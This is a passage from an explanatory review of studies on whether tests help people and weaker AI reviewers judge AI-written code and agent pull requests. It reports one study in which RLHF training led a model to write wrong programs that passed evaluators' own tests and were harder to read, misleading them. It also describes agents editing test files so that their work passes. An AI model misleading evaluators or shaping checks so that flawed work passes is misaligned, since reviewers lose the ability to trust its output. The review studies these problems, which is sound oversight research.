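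The first assistant listed all five programs. The second showed two generated tests, asked the participant whether each should pass, and removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The third did the same but hid the expected results and asked the participant to supply them. Participants who answered correctly had three or four programs left to choose from.

| Average result | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply the expected results |
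|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

(The 84% and 64% don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 15, so they may be estimates from a statistical model.)

The gain in correct judgements was statistically significant only when participants approved or rejected tests. Mental load, which combines five ratings such as effort and stress, was significantly lower with either test-based assistant. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, but answering the questions didn't seem to slow people down.

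It is unclear how much of the gain came from the tests themselves, because answering the questions also shortened the list, and no group saw a shorter list without tests. A random pick would be right 20% of the time among five programs, 25% among four and 33% among three. Better odds of guessing correctly therefore explain little of the rise from 40% to 84%, but participants also had fewer programs to check in the same time.

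The tests also seem to have helped people think about the task. One task was to find the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence" of a list. Participants without tests had trouble asking what this meant until they made up an example, while those with tests could point to a generated one. Writing a useful test from scratch was also hard. Three people who used the plain list for the underscore task chose wrongly. One never ran any code, and the other two wrote tests that didn't expose the fault.

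### A simulated user who always answers correctly

To try TiCoder on many more problems, Fakhoury and colleagues had the reference programs from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, answer its questions in place of a user. Each model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests for every problem. For the version in which the user corrects wrong results, they report an average gain of about 46 percentage points in pass@1 within five questions.

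In the paper's detailed results, the average gain across all seven models and both benchmarks is about 33.5 points rather than 46, or 26 if the simulated user can only approve or reject tests. The figure of 46 may come from an earlier version of the study, since the abstract mentions four models and the four that aren't chat models gained about 44 points on average.

Stronger models had less to gain. With GPT-4-32k on MBPP, one yes-or-no question raised pass@1 from 67.1% to 81.6%, and five raised it to 83.7%. The model wrote at least one correct program for only 87.4% of the problems, so no selection method could exceed that. Putting all the benchmark's tests into the prompt gave 80.9%, slightly less than one question, because a model can be given a test and still write a program that fails it. But this comparison favours TiCoder, which had 100 programs to choose from.

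Real users would gain less, because some questions are too hard to answer and people make mistakes. A single mistake, whether approving a wrong test or rejecting a correct one, removes every correct program.

### Can people recognise a wrong expected result?

The 15 programmers made such mistakes. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. One of its tests used the list [1, 2, 4, 6], for which the correct result is 0. Everyone who saw a test that expected 0 approved it. When the assistant hid the result, half of the participants answered 3.

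People may therefore approve a result they wouldn't have worked out themselves. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a test expecting 3, though the study didn't include one. People did catch more obvious errors. Everyone who saw a test asserting that `Hello_world` contains only lowercase letters and an underscore rejected it.

General rules appear to be harder to judge than single examples. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged postconditions, which are assertions meant to hold for every valid input. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the postconditions for 26 HumanEval functions, and each function had one correct and one incorrect postcondition.

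The participants accepted 74% of the correct postconditions but also 51% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in judging both kinds. If half of all postconditions are correct, a programmer's approval would raise the probability that one is correct from 50% to only about 59%.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the values two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. With shorter names, the incorrect postcondition is:

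```
assert ret == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should be [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1], which keeps both copies of 1 from the first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one judged it correct. For another function, which matches brackets, participants did much better on the incorrect assertion (82% right) than on the correct one (18%), so the overall figures don't show how much results differed between functions.

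Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience with programming, Python or assertions improved accuracy. Explanations didn't help overall either. Participants were less accurate when a comment left out part of what the assertion required than when it described the assertion exactly. They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5). This could matter for bundled tests, because models often explain the tests they write.

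People who accepted an incorrect postcondition took 97 seconds on average, and those who rejected one took 123. In a separate study, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged five postconditions each. When they concluded one was wrong, they had usually found an input for which it failed. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were wrong. TiCoder gives the user a specific input from the start, which may be one reason its participants did well. But the TiCoder and postcondition studies used different people and tasks, so they don't show how much easier examples are to judge than postconditions.

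People can miss flaws in an analysis even when they know its subject. For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), Virk and Liu showed marketing and sales staff plain-language descriptions of data analyses that a model had programmed, without the code or any tests. The participants often missed serious flaws, even though they knew that the AI often made mistakes and the best three could earn a bonus.

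In one task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of the first ten participants noticed, compared with eight of nine in a later group who saw the same kind of analysis with its steps listed separately. In another task, the AI tried to explain sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants missed this despite working in marketing.

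Virk and Liu found that participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than missing elements. If people read tests the same way, they may catch wrong expected results when asked to approve a test suite but miss the cases it leaves out. For example, a user could approve the earlier payment test, in which a customer pays twice in one session, without thinking of a customer who logs in again between attempts.

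Studies of beginners offer little evidence on whether tests help people judge generated code. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, gave 120 students examples of a function's inputs and outputs and asked them to describe the function to a model. The study tested the resulting code automatically, because students who mistakenly accepted wrong code would have moved on without revising their descriptions. Prather and colleagues had earlier found that many students did accept wrong code. Even when told whether the code was correct, the students in the 2024 study often struggled to write a description that worked, so telling beginners that an output is wrong may not be enough to help them fix it.

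### Watching a program run

*Live programming* environments display a program's values next to its code and update them after every edit. Like the print statements that agents often use in place of assertions, they show what the program does and leave the viewer to decide whether it is right. They include no expected result, so they can't mislead anyone with a wrong one, but they reveal a fault only when the program runs on an input that triggers it.

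Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues tested this kind of display with 17 people, most of them students, in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023). Eight used an editor called LEAP with the live display. The other nine used LEAP without it, so they had to run the code and add print statements to see intermediate values. Everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks and saw the same five AI suggestions.

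The first task was to write a program that finds the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string and chooses the alphabetically first pair if there is a tie. None of the suggestions was correct. Three of the nine people without the live display unknowingly submitted a program that handled ties wrongly, which the study counts as *over-reliance*. Nobody with the display did.

In the second task, the program had to calculate statistics about dogs from a table with missing values, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without the display ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions, while nobody with it did. The study calls this *under-reliance*, although running out of time isn't the same as distrusting correct code.

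These differences aren't statistically significant. If three failures were spread at random among the 17 people, all three would be in the group of nine about 12% of the time. Five people in the group of nine failed at least one task, and nobody in the group of eight did. By a standard test, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. However, this second calculation combines two opposite kinds of error, and it wasn't part of the study's analysis.

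The participants' behavior suggests why the display might help. Of the three who submitted a wrong program in the first task, one never ran it, and the other two tested only one suggestion and missed the tie. One of these two had also relied on an incorrect comment in the code that ties were resolved alphabetically. Five of the eight participants with the display discovered the problem by seeing that several letter pairs had the same count. They could see this because the input supplied with the task happened to contain a tie.

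The display also reduced the share of time people spent reading suggestions in the second task, from 30% to 14%. It lowered four of the five measures of mental load in that task but none in the first. Several participants said they cared about the code itself in the letter-pair task because it had to work for any string, whereas the dog table looked like a calculation they would run only once. A display of one run is better suited to judging a single result than a program that people will use on many inputs.

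### Guided testing compared with generated tests

AI can also help people write their own tests without writing the tests for them. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of help with general AI assistants in a study of 18 students, all with less than a year of unit testing experience. Eight used TestCompass, which finds code that the tests haven't run and suggests a behaviour to test, an action that triggers it and the result to expect, but leaves the student to write the test. The other ten used assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, which could write whole tests.

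The students wrote tests for two complete Java programs, one that steers a rover and one that keeps score in bowling:

| Average result | Rover, TestCompass | Rover, general AI | Bowling, TestCompass | Bowling, general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on tests | 73% | 32% | 59% | 23% |
| Number of tests | 12.0 | 28.3 | 17.9 | 27.6 |
| Requirements tested | 85% | 91% | 89% | 96% |
| Mutation score | 79% | 85% | 81% | 92% |
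| Tests with errors | 0% | 0.3% | 11.0% | 2.6% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that TestCompass gave students more practice while producing test suites of mostly comparable quality. Students who used TestCompass did spend more time on their tests, but the evidence for comparable quality is weaker. The general AI group had higher average requirement coverage and mutation scores in both tasks. These differences weren't statistically significant, but a study of 18 people could easily miss a real difference as large as the 11-point gap in mutation scores on the bowling task.

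Students using general AI were also less likely to run their tests. On the rover task, seven of the eight TestCompass users ran a test or looked at a test result at least once, but only five of the ten general AI users did. This difference could also be due to chance, but some students did submit AI-written tests without checking whether they passed, as the agent did in the Django case.

Neither group felt that it knew more about testing afterwards, and the study didn't measure what the students had learned. The general AI users rated their assistants' helpfulness 4.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for TestCompass.

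### Passing tests and false assurance

Passing tests give false assurance if they lead people to accept more wrong programs than the evidence justifies. To test this directly, researchers could show every participant the same code and randomly choose who also sees passing tests written by a model. A short search in October 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist. Kaufman and colleagues note that little research has examined how well developers evaluate generated tests.

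The experiments with people described so far can't answer the question. In TiCoder's study, every program left on the list agreed with the user's answers but only one was correct, so participants knew that agreement didn't prove a program correct. Someone who receives a single program with a passing test suite gets no such reminder. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants to assume that the code was correct. LEAP's display doesn't show a pass or fail result, and the students in the TestCompass study didn't have to accept or reject the programs they tested.

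Other experiments kept the code the same while changing what reviewers knew about it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), 28 participants worked with the same code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and only a randomly chosen group knew that a model had written it. Guo and colleagues varied whether a language model reviewing the code saw a test result. Neither experiment shows how people respond when the tests delivered with code pass.

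The closest evidence that passing tests can give false assurance comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF trains a model by rewarding answers that people are likely to rate highly. People in the study wrote their own tests to help them judge programs that a model produced before and after this training. Before the training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a person's tests, even though the trained model did worse on the benchmark's own tests.

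The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complex code and fewer helper functions. According to the study, the evaluators relied more on testing as a result, and were misled when all their tests passed. This shows that a few passing tests can persuade people to accept a wrong program. But the evaluators had chosen the inputs and expected results themselves, so they may have trusted these tests more than they would trust tests supplied by the model.

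## Do tests help a weaker model review a stronger model's code?

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, accepted the faulty `__isnull` patch when it had only the issue and the patch, but rejected it when it also had the official test result. To measure how much test results help weak reviewers in general, Guo and colleagues kept each reviewer the same and varied the evidence it received.

They collected 154 *traces* from an agent running on GPT-5.4. A trace is the full record of one attempt, including the patch, the commands the agent ran and their output. By the official tests, 101 of the attempts were defective: 76 left out something the issue required, 9 broke older behaviour and 16 changed no code. A second set contained 59 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44 of them defective.

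Six models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, reviewed the patches. Each voted five times to accept a patch, reject it or call it uncertain, and the majority vote became its verdict. Because a reviewer can leave a patch undecided, the study reports two measures in addition to catch and over-rejection. *Decision coverage* is the share of patches that the reviewer accepts or rejects, and *risk* is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Guo and colleagues designed their method on 32 of the GPT-5.4 traces, all from Django, and kept the other 122 for the final evaluation.

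### Reviewing without a test result

The design set contained nine patches with omissions. Llama-3.1-8B, which saw only the issue and the patch, accepted all nine. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the defects. Both models rejected few correct patches, but only because they accepted nearly everything.

An omission is hard to see in a patch because the patch shows only what changed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a 2026 benchmark of review agents, similarly found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was directly visible in the change as when finding it required project knowledge, other files or running the code.

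Giving the reviewers the full trace, with the agent's own test output, didn't solve the problem. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of omissions this way.

Guo and colleagues then had software organise the evidence. It matched the changed code to the requirements and noted possible problems, but did not check them. These notes made reviewers more likely to reject both good and bad patches. On the design set, GPT-4.1 now caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. The bundled tests counted against one correct patch to a PHP formatting tool, which drew a warning because the agent had changed a test file to add two tests for the new behaviour.

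A weak reviewer can use a hint if it is correct. Guo and colleagues removed one logic branch from each of 15 correct patches and told the reviewers what was missing. With the hint, Llama-3.1-8B's detection rate rose from 7% to 100%, and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. But the researchers knew the hints were correct because they had removed the logic themselves.

### Reading the official result

Next, the reviewers learned whether each patch had passed the official tests. Some also kept the unchecked warnings, depending on which format had worked better for that reviewer on the design set. The 122 held-out traces gave these results:

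| Reviewer | Catch, unchecked notes | Over-rejection, unchecked notes | Catch, official result | Over-rejection, official result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Five of the six improved on both measures, and two judged every patch correctly. Larger models weren't consistently better.

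This is an upper bound on how much evidence can help these reviewers, because the official tests also define which patches count as defective. A reviewer who learns that those tests passed has in effect been given the answer, and new work has no official tests to run. The experiment therefore measures whether weak models can read a decisive result and act on it, and most of them could.

The exception is Qwen-2.5-72B, which still rejected almost half of the acceptable patches. In a later rerun, Guo and colleagues examined 198 cases in which it wrongly rejected a patch, and in 173 its reasoning contradicted the evidence it cited. It would claim that the tests had failed while quoting the line showing that they had passed. Llama-3.1-8B made the same mistake on the PHP patch in all five votes, apparently because the issue described how the code failed before the fix. Guo and colleagues conclude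 that software should act on a clear test result without asking a small model to interpret it.

### A new test that must first fail

The deployable version of the method replaces the official tests with a newly generated one. It works through four stages and stops at the first that gives a verdict:

1. Reject the submission if it changes no code.
2. Reject it if an automatic check finds an error that the patch introduced, such as a name that the code uses but never defines.
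3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the issue and the patch, with up to three attempts. Run the test on the original code and keep it only if it fails because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code, and reject the patch if the test fails or accept it if the test passes.
4. If there is no usable test, let Llama-3.1-8B vote on the patch or leave it undecided.

The *fail-first check* in the third stage removes tests that pass without the patch and tests that fail only because of a setup problem. For example, one Django issue concerned inconsistent permissions on uploaded files. The generated test checked for permissions of 644, but a temporary file in the original code had 600, so the test failed because of the reported bug. It passed with the agent's patch, which the method correctly accepted.

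A test can fail on the buggy code and still check too little. In the rounding example, a test that expects 2 for 1.8 fails on `int(x)` and passes after someone replaces `int` with `round`, which still gets 2.5 wrong. In the same way, another Django patch passed a generated test that covered only part of the required behaviour, but failed the official tests.

A test can also be too strict. For a third Django issue, the generated test required something the issue didn't specify, and it failed on both the agent's patch and the official fix. Running the test on the original code can't expose this mistake, because a correct test would fail there too.

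### What a failure and a pass were worth

On the held-out traces, rejecting code because a test failed was correct 82% of the time, and accepting code because a test passed was correct 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failing test can support rejection, but a single passing test can't establish that the code is correct.

These percentages depend heavily on how many patches were bad. The method scored 121 patches (one file was unavailable), and 32 of them, or 26%, were acceptable. Accepting patches at random would therefore have been right 26% of the time, and rejecting them at random 74% of the time. The test results improved on those figures by only four and eight percentage points. Even this comparison overstates the improvement, because about 15 submissions contained no code and were never tested. Among the rest, about 30% were acceptable, the same share as among patches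 that passed the test.

The tests also decided very few cases. The first three stages settled 36 of the 121 submissions, including those without code. The published percentages fit 11 failing tests, nine of them right, and 10 passing tests, three of them right. That would mean three of the five acceptable patches passed, as did seven of the 16 defective ones. If half of the patches had been acceptable and these pass rates had stayed the same, a failure and a pass would each have been right about 58% of the time. There are too few cases to show that failures are generally more informative than passes.

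There is still reason to treat failures and passes differently. If a test's expected result is correct, one failure proves that the program is wrong, while a pass shows only that the program met the test's checks on the inputs it used. But a failure proves nothing if the test requires more than the task does.

### Where the false rejections came from

The method as a whole reached these results:

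| Set | Decision coverage | Risk | Catch | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 121 held-out traces | 89% | 33% | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59 traces | 86% | 26% | 80% | 67% |

The method was wrong more often on the GPT-5.4 submissions than a rule that rejected everything, which would have been wrong on 26% of them. Such a rule would be useless, but the method was not much more useful for getting good patches accepted. It rejected 21 of the 32 acceptable patches, and the published rates imply that it left seven undecided and accepted only four.

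The last stage caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. In that stage, Llama-3.1-8B judged the 85 cases that no earlier stage had settled, again using evidence that nobody had checked. On the patches that both methods decided, the full procedure was not significantly more accurate than the organised notes alone.

Guo and colleagues reran 18 failed tests from the design set in environments closer to the official ones, but got no additional verdicts because the tests themselves were faulty.

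### Tests from the reviewer's side

All of the tests in this procedure came from the reviewing side, not from the agent that wrote the code. The 82% and 30% figures therefore don't describe bundled tests, which may reflect the agent's misunderstanding, and the agent has often edited its work until those tests pass. Even when the test came from the reviewing side, a pass was only weak evidence that the code was correct.

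The test writer also wasn't fully separate from the code writer. It could read the patch, although Guo and colleagues found no design-set test that passed on the agent's patch and failed on the official fix. For the Gemini traces, the same model wrote both the code and the test. The final reviewer was small, but the procedure relied on a much more capable model to write the tests.

A reviewer could apply the fail-first check to bundled tests too. In the `__isnull` case, the agent's test would have failed on both the original code and the patch, which would have led to a rejection. But the check probably wouldn't filter out many bundled tests, because nearly all of Claude's tests failed when Leith undid the code changes that came with them.

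### Stronger models as test writers

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an older model, and it wrote only one usable test per patch at most. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had newer agents write whole suites for 619 issues and ran them on 82,579 patches from other agent runs. The official tests again decided which patches were correct. The last column below applies the results to a group of patches of which 26% are correct, as in the study by Guo and colleagues:

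| Author of the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Correct among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 43% |

With these suites, a pass would be much better evidence than the 30% suggests. The comparison is rough, because Lu and colleagues used different issues and left out those that most models could easily reproduce. The suites also did not accept between a quarter and three fifths of the correct patches, depending on the model.

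Here too, a test suite that failed on the original code could still misjudge patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites failed on the original code and passed on the official fix for 59.3% of the issues, but they also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one for only 9.2% of the issues.

One of its tests concerned Caddy, a web server that couldn't start when a global setting listed more than one address. The test failed on the original code and passed on the official fix. But it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. It also required an error when the setting was empty, though the official tests don't. The issue mentioned neither the order nor the error. The test accepted only 49.1% of the patches that counted as correct, although some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the official tests.

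Making tests less strict can let more wrong code pass. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes generated tests that rejected 68.0% of one model's correct patches and 80.9% of another's, often because they required patches to match details of the developer's own solution. Revising the tests lowered these rates by 34 and 32 percentage points, but the tests then accepted more wrong patches, by 16 and 18 points. GPT-6 Astra, not a person, judged which patches were correct.

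### Reviewers that run their own tests

A reviewer can also write and run tests as it investigates. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tried this with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model. It judged contest programs, many of them by more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. One benchmark mixed correct and wrong programs, while the other contained only wrong ones:

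| The judge | Correct verdicts, mixed programs | Wrong programs rejected, easier set | Wrong programs rejected, harder set | Wrong programs with a proven failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reads the program | 65.1% | 86.9% | 87.6% | 16.1% |
| Can run tests | 71.4% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 40.6% |
| Can run tests, after training | 87.4% | 87.6% | 83.4% | 62.7% |

(The last column covers both benchmarks. It counts the cases where the judge supplied a valid input on which the program failed.)

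When the untrained judge could run tests, it found more real failures but also accepted more wrong programs. It may have treated finding no failure as evidence that a program was correct, or it may have rejected too many programs when it could only read them. Two thirds of the mixed programs were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 66.7%, slightly more than the judge scored by reading. A larger DeepSeek model changed in the same way when it could run tests.

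When Deng and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts during training, the model almost stopped running code and its accuracy stayed below 60%. They therefore gave most of the reward for finding an input that broke the program. In one such run, 78% of the programs that the trained judge accepted for hard problems were correct, compared with a third of all the programs it judged for those problems. Contest problems state their requirements precisely, so a judge would probably do worse on ordinary issues.

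The evidence for software projects is thinner. Guo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 search the code and run commands on 40 of the GPT-5.4 traces. It decided 55% of them with a risk of 36%, while their four-stage method had a risk of 46% on the same traces. But GPT-4.1 ran less than one command per trace on average, so the experiment barely measured the effect of running tests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that access to the repository and the ability to run code helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of running code from that of reading more of it.

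### What the author's test runs can add

A reviewer of bundled tests may also be able to see how the agent's tests behaved while it worked. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol such records for 339 pieces of code by three agents. It was at least as strong as the models it reviewed, so this isn't a test of weak reviewers. The study measured how many of 882 known problems it found, but not how many of its other complaints were false:

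| What the reviewer received besides the code | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full record | 25.9% |
| The request and the agent's messages, without commands or test output | 29.0% |
| The full record, which it first turned into a list of questions | 30.4% |

Most of the gain didn't depend on test output. The reviewer found more problems when the record left out test output than when the record was complete, perhaps because it read only about a tenth of the complete record. Some of the gain may come from the request, which the reviewer didn't receive when it had only the code.

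The record was most useful when it gave the reviewer something to test. In one task for FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, the agent had to add a setting that could be on, off or unspecified. One of the agent's tests failed because the wrong setting took priority. The agent fixed the code, and all 11 tests passed. The reviewer saw the earlier failure in the record and asked whether the fix also worked when one group of web addresses contained another. It wrote a small check for that case and found that the code had turned "unspecified" into "off".

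## What happens to agent-written tests in real code review?

In open-source projects, review usually happens through pull requests. Each one shows the proposed changes with a description, and automated checks often run the project's tests on the changed code. Other people can comment, and a maintainer then merges the changes or closes the request without merging. An agent's tests appear in the pull request alongside its code.

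Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses the dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It lists 932,791 GitHub pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It also records comments, reviews, commits and related issues for 33,596 of them, which come from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity).

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that agents opened all 33,596 of these pull requests between late December 2024 and July 2025. The data therefore provide little evidence about the agents of late 2026. Only 39.7% of the requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's.

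### How often agents include tests

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, measured the share of these pull requests that added or changed at least one test file. It rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. But the January figure covers only Devin, whose share stayed near a third throughout. Most of the rise came from Codex, which opened about 65% of the pull requests and included test changes in 31% of its own in May and 58% in July. Without Codex, the July figure would be about 38%.

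The share also depends on the task. Codex included tests in 55% of its new features, 36% of its bug fixes and 8% of its documentation changes. Cursor included them in 30% of features and 27% of fixes.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) covers only Java and Python and excludes comment-only changes. Of the 4,387 pull requests that changed non-test code, 2,176 (49.6%) also changed test files.

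When the first version of a pull request included all of its test files, at least one of those files changed before the request closed in 59% of Devin's requests and 45% of Copilot's, but in only 4% of Codex's. Haque and colleagues couldn't reliably tell whether a person or the agent made these edits.

### Do the tests run the new code?

A pull request can include tests that never touch the code it changes. To check for this, Dipongkor and colleagues ran the test suites of 44 projects on merged pull requests and measured coverage of the added lines only. Where an agent had changed tests, they ran the suite again without those changes:

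| Result | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| Added lines run by the project's existing tests | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests that included test changes | 64 | 605 |
| Coverage in these without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Coverage in these with the agent's test changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests where the agent's test changes raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

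In most cases, the agent's tests ran no more of the new code than the existing tests did. In Java, this was often because the existing tests already ran every added line. Tests that add no coverage can still be useful, as in the late-fee example, where new assertions caught more faults without running any additional lines. In Python, the existing tests rarely ran every added line. About three quarters of the Python requests that gained no coverage added tests, but these ran other code.

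The Python figures may be too low. Python runs most `import` lines as soon as a file loads, but the tests missed 58% of the added `import` lines, so many of the changed files never loaded. Some tests may have failed to start in the researchers' setup even though they would have run in the project's own. The Java figures come from only ten projects, which were smaller than most in the dataset.

Error handling was a weak spot, as it was when Shi and colleagues emptied `catch` blocks. The tests missed 81% of the added error-handling lines in Python and 86% in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines.

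### Does each change come with a matching check?

Even a test that runs the new code may be the wrong kind of check for the change. For instance, a new interface between two components needs a test that uses both. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tried to measure this by pairing four kinds of development work with the kind of check each one needs. They compared 1,454 agent-written pull requests with 1,454 human-written ones from the same projects, created within 90 days of each other and matched on size where possible.

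Under a fixed rule for unit tests, a pull request that changes a program's logic needs either a new test or an existing test file whose name suggests that it covers the changed code. Agents met this requirement in 57.7% of the cases where it applied, and people in 51.6%. Dautovi and Wu had predicted that agents would do worse.

The 6.1-point gap may have little to do with testing habits, because agents' requests were larger and more often linked to an issue. When Dautovi and Wu gave both groups the same mix of sizes and issue links, the gap fell to 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 7.1. The rule is also crude, because a file with the right name may not test the changed code.

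A language model judged the other three pairs, including whether an interface change came with an integration test. Agents led by 16 to 18 points on these pairs, and by 7 to 11 after adjustment for size, issue links and the presence of tests. The model's judgments may partly reflect how well the agents described their work.

These results are hard to trust. Dautovi and Wu had required VeeReview to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time on every pair. Its agreement ranged from 4% to 60%, and was 44% on the unit-test pair. The two human raters barely agreed with each other either, scoring 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a pull request contains the right check, and better software alone wouldn't fix that.

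### Merge rates with and without tests

In the data from Dipongkor and colleagues, developers merged 1,346 of the 2,176 pull requests with test changes (62%) and 1,692 of the 2,211 without them (77%). This difference alone doesn't show that including tests lowers a request's chances of being merged.

But a gap like this can appear even if tests don't affect any decision. Suppose maintainers ignore tests and merge 90% of small changes and 50% of large ones. If 30% of the requests with tests are small, maintainers will merge 62% of all requests with tests. If two thirds of the requests without tests are small, they will merge 77% of all requests without tests.

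Requests with tests are in fact much larger, as the figures from Haque and colleagues show for each agent. They cover every programming language and only requests that had been closed:

| Agent | Median lines changed, without and with tests | Merged without tests | Merged with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 183, 1,736 | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| Codex | 39, 133 | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Copilot | 49, 323 | 53.8% | 56.8% |
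| Cursor | 139, 852 | 75.6% | 71.6% |
| Devin | 78, 335 | 60.6% | 44.1% |

For four of the five agents, merge rates with and without tests differ by at most four percentage points, and two of the four did slightly better with tests. Only Devin has a large gap. The results vary more among pull requests linked to an issue, where Codex also did worse with tests (81.5% against 93.4%) and Cursor did better (86.2% against 77.8%).

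Several other differences could affect the overall comparison:

- Documentation changes made up 38% of the Java requests without tests, and a maintainer can often approve those quickly.
- Merge rates vary greatly between projects. Agents' requests that Dautovi and Wu could match with a human one had a merge rate of 55.8%, compared with 79.4% for the rest. One project alone supplied about a quarter of the agents' requests in their study.
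- Only 8.3% of the projects received requests from more than one agent, so the effects of agent and project are hard to separate.
- Dipongkor and colleagues seem to count requests that were still open as not merged. For most agents, requests with tests took longer to close, so more of them may have been waiting.

Neither team adjusts its analysis beyond splitting the results by agent, or compares requests of the same size and kind within the same project. Even that comparison might mislead, because developers may ask for tests more often when a change is risky.

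Tests alone don't seem to put maintainers off. Of the 495 requests that changed only test files, developers merged 430, or 87%.

### Why people merge or reject

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, 2026) read 717 agent pull requests from popular projects to find the reasons behind the decisions. Of the 353 rejected requests, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons unrelated to quality, such as someone having already made the same change or the discussion having stopped. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

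This may help explain Devin's low merge rate. Only 24% of its rejected requests showed a clear failure, while 45% closed for unrelated reasons. Its requests with tests also stayed open for a median of 39 hours, compared with about three and a half hours for those without, which left more time for another change to replace them.

Of 364 merged requests, 79.1% showed no feedback that led to a revision. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after a reviewer's comments, and in another 7.7% a reviewer changed the code directly. These interventions commonly concerned missing tests, the setup of automated checks or project conventions, and less often the main function of the code. Some reviewers insist on tests, but most merges have no record of what reviewers thought of the tests.

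Some pull requests that include tests may be closed without anyone reviewing them. Half of Codex's closed pull requests with tests closed within about 36 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read 133 changed lines. But a developer may have read the code before Codex opened the pull request, since Codex does this through the account of whoever started it.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in another collection of GitHub projects, over half of the agents' merged pull requests in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human requests. The developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' requests. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

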